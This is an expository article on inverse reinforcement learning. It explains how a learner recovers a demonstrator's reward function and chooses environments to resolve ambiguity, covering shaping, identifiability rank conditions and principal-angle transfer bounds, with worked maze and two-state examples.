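# Choosing environments to recover an agent's true reward function

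## Inferring a reward from behaviour and choosing where to observe it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want but cannot write it as a formula.

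Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inferring the wrong reward is acceptable when the goal is only to copy a skill, as long as the copy works, but not when the goal is to learn what the agent prefers. The true reward is also useful in practice because it still applies when the surroundings change and the old behaviour no longer fits.

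Behaviour in a single environment usually fits many different rewards. Some methods therefore let the learner (the algorithm that infers the reward) choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. The demonstrator is the person or program whose reward the learner is trying to recover. Most papers call it "the expert", although it doesn't need to be highly skilled.

### Rewards, policies and regret

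The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of reaching each next state from a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The states, actions and dynamics make up the environment, while the reward function belongs to the demonstrator.

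For example, maze 1 is a small grid of squares. Each square is a state, and an action moves the agent to a neighbouring square unless a wall is in the way. Square x has a reward of 1, all the others have 0, and the episode ends when the agent reaches x. The shortest route from the start to x takes four moves. If the agent first steps in the wrong direction, it needs at least six in total.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t moves by γᵗ. The value of a policy is the average total discounted reward from following it. With γ = 0.9, the four-move route has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and the six-move route has a value of about 0.531.

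The difference between those two numbers, 0.125, is the regret of taking the longer route. In general, a policy's regret in an environment is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen policy, both calculated with the true reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses regret as the loss from acting on a mistaken estimate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) calls its version suboptimality. An estimate can have the wrong numbers and still cause no regret. For example, if the learner concludes that x is worth 2 instead of 1, the best route is the same.

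Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. At the start of maze 1, Q is 0.656 for the correct direction and 0.531 for the wrong one.

### The inverse problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To choose among the rewards that fit, they picked one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, which a linear program can do efficiently. The designers of the algorithm chose this tie-break, and it carries no information about the demonstrator.

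Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that inferring a reward from behaviour stays ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and show that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can help identify the reward. Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem already allowed for this. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) report it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner receives a model of the environment, the agent's sensory inputs, and measurements of the agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances".

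### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume how the reward produced that behaviour. Skalse and Abate find that most algorithms make one of three such assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal and only takes actions with the highest Q-value. Each observed action then rules out every reward under which it is suboptimal, but a single mistake by the demonstrator permanently rules out the true reward.

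A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The temperature, 1/β, sets how random the choices are, though some papers call β itself the temperature. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts completely at random, and as β grows without limit the behaviour approaches the optimal policy (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If the start of maze 1 offers just the two directions, a demonstrator with β = 7.8 picks the right one about 73% of the time.

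The third model is the entropy-regularised demonstrator. This demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

expected sum of γᵗ × (reward at step t + α × entropy of the action choice at step t).

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the weight α acts as the temperature. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" Q that accounts for the demonstrator's own future randomness. A Boltzmann demonstrator errs at each step but plans as if it would never err again. Skalse and Abate illustrate the appeal of the entropy version with two train routes, one direct and one slightly faster but with several connections. A traveller who might miss a connection has good reason to take the direct train, even though a perfect traveller would take the faster route.

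The two noisy models can disagree even when all routes are equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally rewarding routes between two places. One route splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a stretch before they part. The paper's entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at each junction, so the route that splits off first gets one half and the others get a quarter each. The Boltzmann probabilities change on the return trip, where the junctions come in a different order, which is awkward when inferring preferences from route choices.

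### From demonstrations to an estimate

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every candidate reward. The learner starts with a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour. It multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have behaved as observed, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to the problem with a Boltzmann-type likelihood. They argued that a typical problem has too little information to identify a single reward, and gave a four-state example in which at least three quite different rewards explain the same policy. The prior can include knowledge about the task. If only a few squares are likely to be goals, it can favour rewards that are low nearly everywhere and high in a few places. The posterior usually can't be computed exactly, so their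 algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards, visiting each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. They also proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward.

Maximum-entropy inference usually returns one reward instead of a distribution over rewards. Ziebart and colleagues describe each state by a list of features and take the reward to be a sum of those features with unknown weights θ. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference beyond what the counts require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(θ · f), where f is the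 path's total feature counts. The method finds θ by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is also how the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it. Each step changes the weights by the difference between the observed feature counts and those that the current weights predict. Later work uses "causal" entropy when the dynamics are random. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that "causal" means each action may depend on the states so far, but not on how the trajectory will turn out.

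### Combining environments

Both kinds of inference extend easily to several environments, provided that the demonstrator's reward is the same in all of them. Suppose that the learner sees demonstration τ₁ in an environment with dynamics T₁, then τ₂ under T₂, and so on. Once the reward R and the dynamics are fixed, nothing that happened in one environment affects what the demonstrator does in the next. The demonstrations are then independent, and the likelihoods multiply:

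P(τ₁, …, τₙ | R) = P(τ₁ | R, T₁) × … × P(τₙ | R, Tₙ).

Kleine Buening and colleagues use this product for the Bayesian case. For maximum entropy they take logarithms, so the product becomes a sum over pairs of a demonstration and its dynamics. The learner can pick T₂ after seeing τ₁ without harm, because the choice depends only on data it already has and so adds no evidence about R.

Ziebart and colleagues had relied on the same principle, but their learner did not choose what it observed. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and divided it into about 13,000 trips. Each passenger's destination created a slightly different decision process. They assumed that a driver's preferences, such as a dislike of hard left turns, did not depend on the destination, so they could fit one set of weights to all the training trips. On trips held back for testing,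 the predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the Boltzmann model is statistically significant but small.

Two mazes are enough to show what a say in it is worth. Suppose the learner considers two rewards equally likely:

- Reward A gives 1 for reaching square x and nothing for any other square.
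- Reward B gives 1 for x and 0.7 for square y.

The episode ends at whichever of the two squares the demonstrator reaches first. In maze 1, the only way to y leads through x, so no demonstrator can collect the reward at y. Every path therefore has the same probability under A as under B, whichever of the three models is used. After the learner watches the demonstrator walk to x, the odds between A and B are still even, and more demonstrations in this maze would not change them.

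The learner now moves some walls to make maze 2, where the demonstrator starts at a fork and cannot turn back after choosing a path. One path reaches y in two moves and the other reaches x in twelve. With γ = 0.9, going to x is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28, under either reward. Going to y is worth nothing under A and 0.7 × 0.9², or about 0.57, under B. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 7.8 therefore goes to x with probability 0.9 if the reward is A, and to y with probability 0.9 if it is B.

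The demonstrator goes to y, which was nine times as likely under B as under A, so the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second trip to y would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the probability to about 0.99. If the demonstrator had gone to x first, the probability of B would have fallen to 0.1. If the demonstrator were exactly optimal, a single visit to y would have raised the probability of B to 1.

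Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the maze. If B is the truth and the learner acts on A, its regret in maze 1 is zero, because both rewards lead to x. In maze 2 it walks twelve moves to x, and its regret is about 0.28. So confusing the two rewards causes regret in the same maze where they can be told apart. Kleine Buening and colleagues built a larger version of this situation, with three goal squares worth 1 each, lava squares worth −1 and a discount factor of 0.9. In a fixed maze their demonstrator heads for the nearest goal every time, so the learner finds out nothing about where the other two are from repeated demonstrations.

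### The loop

Methods that choose environments mostly share one procedure. The learner has a set of candidate environments and a budget of demonstrations, and it repeats these steps:

1. Choose an environment from the candidates.
2. Observe one or more demonstrations in it.
3. Update the estimate of the reward, using all the demonstrations so far.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the budget is spent.

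The methods differ mainly in how they select an environment in step 1. The rule might favour, for example, the environment where the current estimate could do worst or the most informative one. The set-ups also differ in smaller ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues take two demonstrations per maze in their grid experiment, and five or ten per environment in their continuous control tasks. Villin and colleagues take one per round in their experiments, and begin by cycling through all the candidates because the first estimates are too poor to guide a choice. Bajgar and colleagues let the learner set a parameter that can change the environment's dynamics or just its starting state, though their experiments vary only the starting state.

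The budget counts demonstrations rather than computing time because a demonstration usually takes up a person's time. Villin and colleagues note that in robotics, each one needs a skilled human operator. For the same reason, the learner cannot generate thousands of random environments, as is common when training reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that can make many attempts with little effort. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect to work with a handful of rounds. Bajgar and colleagues add that the risky situations where good behaviour matters most may rarely appear in ordinary recordings, so the learner should not rely on waiting for them.

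Choosing environments makes sense only if changing the environment takes little effort compared with collecting another demonstration, which is often the case. Someone can add a wall to a maze or move an object in a few moments. A robotics lab can vary the placement, mass or friction of the things a robot handles, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions. Even outdoors, a different car or time of day is a new environment. When environments take a lot of work to build, Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose from a small new batch each round, so nobody has to prepare the whole set in advance.

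## Which parts of a reward can be recovered from behaviour

Moving some walls was enough to separate reward A from reward B, but other pairs of rewards can't be separated however the learner rearranges the maze. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call the first case experimental ambiguity. The rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so more environments can remove the ambiguity. They call the second case representational ambiguity, where no experiment can separate the rewards, usually because they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment.

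### Ambiguity that no experiment removes

The amount of representational ambiguity depends on the assumptions. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states alone and assume an optimal demonstrator. Two rewards then lead to the same behaviour in every environment exactly when one is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The multiplication is a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars, and the constant is an amount every policy collects at every step. For four states, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore represent the same preferences, and choosing one over the other causes no regret in any environment. Amin and Singh use the second, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, as the standard version.

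Adding the constant leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged only if the process never stops. In mazes 1 and 2 the episode ends at a goal, so a bonus of 0.5 on every move would make it worthwhile for the agent to wander forever.

A reward that is constant everywhere causes a different problem. Like the zero reward that Ng and Russell described, it makes every policy optimal in every environment, so observing the demonstrator in more environments can't rule it out. Amin and Singh add that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent demonstrator, who might happen to behave exactly like one who wants to reach square x. An algorithm that answered "indifferent" in that case would be wrong about every demonstrator who does want to reach x. They therefore only require an algorithm to succeed when the true reward isn't constant. Indifference is easier to detect in noisy demonstrators.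 With a constant reward, a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, so a steady preference for one action is evidence against indifference.

The scale of a reward can also be recovered if part of the reward is already known. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), the demonstrator acts on the sum of a known task reward and a private reward that stays the same across tasks. For example, the task might be to park a car, and the private reward might include a dislike of boxing in the neighbours. The learner can then measure this dislike by how much task reward the driver gives up to avoid boxing them in. Amin and colleagues prove that only the additive constant remains unknown.

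Knowing the demonstrator's temperature also lets a learner recover the scale of the reward. If one action's Q-value is higher than the other's by 1 and the inverse temperature β is 1, a Boltzmann demonstrator picks it 73% of the time. If the reward were twice as large, the figure would be 88%. But a learner that doesn't know β can't tell a doubled reward from a doubled β. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by setting the demonstrator's temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in units of that temperature.

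### Potential shaping

When the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, a single environment leaves a larger family of rewards that fit. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. This change is potential shaping. The agent receives Φ(s) for acting in state s, and pays back the discounted potential of the state it moves to. Over a whole path, each payment cancels against the next receipt, and only the potential of the starting state is left. Every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. (Many papers write the formula with the opposite sign, which just means using −Φ as the potential.)

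Here is a small example. An agent has two states, 0 and 1. The action "stay" keeps it where it is and "switch" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9 and the true reward is zero everywhere. With potentials Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 1, the shaped reward is:

| | stay | switch |
|---|---|---|
| state 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| state 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Every action is equally good in both states under this reward, even though it seems to strongly favour switching out of state 1. An agent that stays in state 1 forever collects 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 1 after discounting. An agent that starts in state 1 and keeps switching gets 1 each time it leaves and loses 0.9 each time it returns, which also adds up to 1 after discounting. From state 0, every plan is worth 0. The zero reward also makes every action equally good, so the two rewards fit the same behaviour.

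Now suppose that the learner changes the environment so that both actions in state 1 lead back to state 1. The shaped reward there is still 1 for "switch" and 0.1 for "stay", so an agent with that reward now prefers "switch" by 0.9, while an agent with the zero reward is still indifferent. If both agents are entropy-regularised with α = 1, the first picks "switch" in state 1 about 71% of the time and the second 50%, so repeated observation distinguishes them. If the demonstrator is optimal, a single "stay" in state 1 rules out the shaped reward, but no number of switches would rule out the zero reward.

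The rewards can be told apart only because they depend on the state and action alone. If rewards could also depend on the next state, the shaped reward could be Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) for each move. In the changed environment, that would be 0.1 for both actions, so the agent would again be indifferent. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics, so no choice of environments can detect it. The guarantees for several environments therefore assume that the reward depends only on the state and action.

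Shaping also accounts for everything that one environment leaves open about an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Cao and colleagues show that if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy π exactly, the rewards that fit are

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

with one reward for each choice of the function v. The function v turns out to be the demonstrator's own value function, which the policy doesn't reveal. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k−1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and n numbers are left over. In the two-state example, the policy supplies two of the four numbers. The difficulty is that an agent may choose an action for what it pays now or for where it leads, and the policy shows only the combined effect. Economists had met this problem earlier. According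 to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar established the result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to study people who make a series of decisions.

An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves even more open, because the policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose that a mistaken reward fits an entropy-regularised demonstrator in two environments. In the first, it must differ from the true reward by shaping with some potential v, and in the second by shaping with some potential w. The difference between the two rewards is the same in both cases, so

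v(s) − γ₁ E₁[v(s′)] = w(s) − γ₂ E₂[w(s′)] for every state and action,

where the subscripts mark the two environments' discount factors and dynamics. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces v or w to be constant. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant.

The two-state example passes this test. "Stay" works the same way in both versions, so the equations for "stay" give v = w. "Switch" in state 1 leads to state 0 in the first version and to state 1 in the second, so its equation reduces to v(0) = v(1). Therefore v is constant, and the reward is known up to an added constant.

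For larger problems, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces the test to finding the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. The matrix holds the coefficients of the equations, with one row for each pair of state and action. It has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states, because v and w each have one unknown per state. Constant potentials always solve the equations, so the rank can't exceed 2|S| − 1. The paper proves that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches that maximum. In the two-state example, the matrix has four rows, one of which follows from the others, so the rank is 3, the maximum for two states.

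The condition is often easy to meet when the dynamics change everywhere. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank reached its maximum of 35 in all 100 trials. They also tested a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go to a random neighbouring square, and a slip parameter of 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other was enough to meet the condition.

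A learner recovers much less of the reward from small local changes to the environment. Changing the outcome of one action in one state alters one row of the matrix and so raises the rank by at most 1. Two identical environments have rank |S|, so with a fixed discount factor the learner must change the outcomes of at least |S| − 1 state-action pairs to recover the whole reward. In a 100-square maze, a new wall between two squares blocks two moves, one from each side, and removes at most 2 of the 99 unknowns that matter. A learner that can only move walls must therefore move many of them or start out knowing more about the reward.

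The demonstrations can also come from the same dynamics with two different discount factors. This is enough in the two-state example, because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to calculate them. The condition here is that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. The learner must also know both discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the rank condition fails in every environment whenever part of the state evolves regardless of what the agent does, as the weather or a market price might. If someone loves sunshine but can't affect the weather, their choices never reveal that preference, so watching them in more climates doesn't help. The missing information matters only if someone later acts on the recovered reward in an environment where the weather can be controlled.

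This suggests the weaker goal of recovering enough of the reward to act well in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition, again in terms of ranks. The old environments suffice if watching a demonstrator in the new one would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a grid with 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent around. The reward was never identifiable, since the wind is outside the agent's control. But after demonstrations under four wind distributions, further demonstrations revealed nothing more about the reward, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind distribution.

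### Narrowing the reward in advance

Prior knowledge about the form of the reward can substitute for extra environments. If the reward depends only on the state, one environment may be enough for an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Cao and colleagues give a simple test of whether it is enough when the dynamics are deterministic. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when every pair of states is connected by a chain of these links.

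An endless maze in which every action moves the agent by one square fails this test. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no link joins black squares to white ones. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every white one therefore changes no decision. If the agent can also wait in place, the colours become linked and this ambiguity disappears. The result assumes that some state-only reward fits the observed policy, and often none does.

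The other common restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a company that decides how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. With 400 states, the matrix for two environments had a rank of 552, well short of the 799 required. They then restricted the reward to three features, namely sales, the capital left after depreciation, and new investment. The enlarged matrix had the full rank of 803, so the learner could recover all three weights exactly. No combination of these features is constant, so the reward's additive constant was also determined. The recovered reward is only correct if the features are right, which the calculation doesn't test.

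Even when a reward is described by weights on features, behaviour may not fully determine those weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a maximum-entropy-style fitting loss, two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the loss has no curvature along the direction of their difference. The learner can therefore look for undetermined directions by checking the curvature of the loss.

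### How different the environments need to be

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that with estimated policies and dynamics, the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution. Rolland and colleagues give a margin for errors in the dynamics. The second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to losing rank, must be greater than the error in the dynamics multiplied by √(2|A|) and by the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the singular value must be more than about 2.5 times the error.

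Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can recover a badly wrong reward when the policies are only approximately known. Their example also has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. The rank condition holds as long as this effect isn't zero. But a demonstrator who wants to be in state 1 and one who wants to avoid it behave identically in the first environment and almost identically in the second. With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner could easily infer the opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, a policy trained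 on that reward tends to leave it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. For each environment, the possible shaping changes form a subspace of the space of rewards. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces point. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the wider the margin by which the condition holds.

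If we ignore the constants, demonstrations in one environment place the true reward inside a narrow band, whose width reflects the limited data. A second environment gives another band. The overlap is small if the bands cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel, in which case a reward far from the true one can fit the demonstrations about as well.

In the earlier two-state example, the second principal angle between the original environment and the changed one is about 32 degrees. If "switch" in state 1 fails only 10% of the time instead of always, the angle falls to about 2.0 degrees, but the rank is still 3.

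Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn the angle into a guarantee. Suppose that both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. Then a policy trained on that reward, under any dynamics at all, has a regret of at most

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the type of randomness in the demonstrator's choices. With the other constants equal, going from 32 degrees to 2.0 makes the guarantee about 250 times weaker.

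A reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to a new environment if the largest principal angle between the two is small. So learning a reward that works everywhere requires environments that differ a lot, but the original environment is enough if the learner will only ever act in a slightly modified version of it.

These guarantees come with very large constants. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ), and also as the temperature falls. Temperature matters because a demonstrator who almost never makes mistakes reveals little about how bad the alternatives are. The bounds describe the worst case and may not be tight. They also depend on the demonstrator's randomness, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for exactly optimal demonstrators without further restrictions on the reward.

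Their experiment agrees with the theory. They recovered a reward from demonstrations on two windy grids, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. A stronger wind makes the two grids more different. As the wind, and therefore the angle, increased, the recovered reward came closer to the true one and transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged controls. But they used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per environment, while methods for choosing environments aim for a handful of rounds, so the experiment mostly supports the direction of the effect.

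The angle is also useful for building tests. Villin and colleagues generate sets of dynamics by optimising the angles between them towards a chosen value. They can make all pairs about equally different, or make some environments stand out from the rest.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

After the last demonstration, many rewards often still fit, but the learner still has to act. One approach is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each time step has its own unknown potential. Their first rule is to choose the reward that changes the fewest times. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new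 period. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time.

Their second rule is to express the reward with as few features as possible, which the algorithm must discover itself. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard to do exactly, so they use a standard convex approximation. In their grid experiments, both rules produced rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. But this preference for simplicity comes from the designer, and if a demonstrator's goals did change often, the recovered reward would be too simple.

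A learner with no such knowledge can still decide how cautious to be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the behaviour and treat it as the true one, which often fails in new environments. Others minimise the worst-case regret over the rewards that fit, which can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. The rest minimise the average regret over those rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method does.

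Averaging requires a prior, and an obvious choice is the one Ramachandran and Amir proposed, under which all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before the learner sees any behaviour. For example, one path at a fork might lead to a place with ten things to do and the other to a place with only one. The best of ten random rewards is usually higher than a single random reward, so under this prior the demonstrator is more likely to take the first path.

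They construct priors that give every policy the same weight in the observed environment, then average the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour. For an optimal demonstrator, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the other actions in the visited states. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, it is log π(a | s), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero everywhere. This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator chose each action for its own sake.

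An agent trained on this average reward tries to repeat the demonstrated actions, as Lazzati and Metelli's simulations confirm. In one simulation, the demonstrator moves right for a few steps and stops, and the new environment reverses the controls. The trained agent still favours the action "right", which now takes it left. This is reasonable if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but if the demonstrator was trying to get somewhere, the agent goes the wrong way. The averaging is neutral between policies in the old environment, but it still commits the learner to one explanation of the demonstrated behaviour. The equal weighting also may not carry over to the new environment.

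In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the same two researchers take a more cautious line. They show that the best reward to use may not fit the observations, because a compromise can perform better than a reward chosen arbitrarily from those that fit. Which reward is best depends on the use, such as planning in a new environment or ranking policies. The later version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, makes robustness the central aim. According to PaperNotes' summary, the learner chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that remain possible.

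Hao and colleagues settle the ambiguity by convention. They choose an "anchor" policy and fix the average reward it earns in each state, for example by setting the reward for a certain action to 0 everywhere. Only one reward in each shaping family satisfies the convention, so there is a single reward to estimate. But the demonstrations don't show whether the convention is true. In the two-state example, setting the reward for "stay" to 0 selects the zero reward. An agent trained on the zero reward would be indifferent between actions in the changed environment. If the shaped reward were the true one, the agent might stay in state 1 forever and collect a total of 1, when always choosing "switch" would have earned 10.

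Once the convention is in place, the usual procedure estimates the reward in the original environment and then plans with it in the new one, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues' main contribution is to solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of those errors. The two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, but the joint method is predicted to do better with limited data, and it did so in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The joint method needs data from the original environment that cover the situations that matter in the new one. Both procedures use the same convention, so better estimation can't correct a wrong convention, but a demonstration in a well-chosen second environment might.

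## Choosing environments that rule out the most reward functions

The earliest methods for choosing environments treat each reward function as either possible or impossible. They assume the demonstrator is optimal, so each observed policy permanently rules out some reward functions. The learner looks for environments that will rule out the most.

### Turning a policy into inequalities

Suppose the learner sees the demonstrator's whole policy π. Ng and Russell describe the rewards that fit π using the fact that a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. If rewards depend only on the state, the demonstrator gets the same immediate reward whatever it does, so only the value of the next state matters. The expected value of the next state must therefore be at least as high after the observed action as after any other.

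To turn this into a condition on the reward, write the rewards as a vector R with one number per state. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under π. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next one, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition becomes

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

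where P_a holds the probabilities for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The learner knows the dynamics and the policy, so R is the only unknown. Each row of the formula is a linear inequality, in which some weighted sum of the rewards can't be negative.

Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a plane in the space of rewards. In a maze with 100 squares, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, one policy gives 400 inequalities, one for each square and each action not taken. Amin and Singh also assume known upper and lower limits on the rewards. The rewards that satisfy every condition form the consistent set, which is a convex body with flat faces. A policy from another environment adds more inequalities, and the new consistent set contains only the rewards from the old one that also fit the new policy.

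For example, suppose that only squares x and y have positive rewards, the discount factor is 0.8, and the demonstrator can stay on a square and collect its reward at every step. The learner builds a maze where y is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. The demonstrator goes to y and stays there. Going to y is worth 0.8⁴R(y)/(1 − 0.8), and going to x is worth 0.8¹¹R(x)/(1 − 0.8), so

R(y)/R(x) ≥ 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

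If the learner then moves x to within 6 steps and the demonstrator goes to x, the ratio is at most 0.8², or 0.64. In general, if x is k steps further away than y, the demonstrator's choice shows whether the ratio is above or below 0.8ᵏ. The learner can therefore use walls to measure the demonstrator's preferences, but only against the thresholds 0.8ᵏ where k is a whole number.

The consistent set never shrinks to a single point, because it always contains the zero reward and the rescaled and shifted copies of the true reward that no experiment can distinguish from the true reward. With more than two states, these copies form a flat slice with no volume, so the volume of the consistent set can still shrink towards zero.

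### When the learner can build any environment

Amin and Singh first consider a learner that can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states. Their method uses two actions and begins by finding the states with the highest and lowest rewards. To compare two states, the learner sets the dynamics so that one action keeps the demonstrator in its current state and the other moves it to the second state. If the demonstrator stays, its current state is at least as good as the second, whatever the discount factor.

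One environment can include many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, finding the best one takes seven rounds (100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2, 1). A similar search finds the worst state in another seven.

The learner then measures every other state against these two. On the standard scale, the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, and the learner makes it impossible to leave either of them. In each remaining state, the demonstrator can stay forever or take a gamble, which leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble is worth the same as staying in a state with reward p. If the demonstrator takes it, the state's reward is at most p, and if the demonstrator stays, the reward is at least p. The learner sets the next p to the middle of the remaining interval, which is an ordinary binary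 search. For a state with a true reward of 0.3, the first three gambles go as follows:

| Probability p of the best state | Demonstrator's choice | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |

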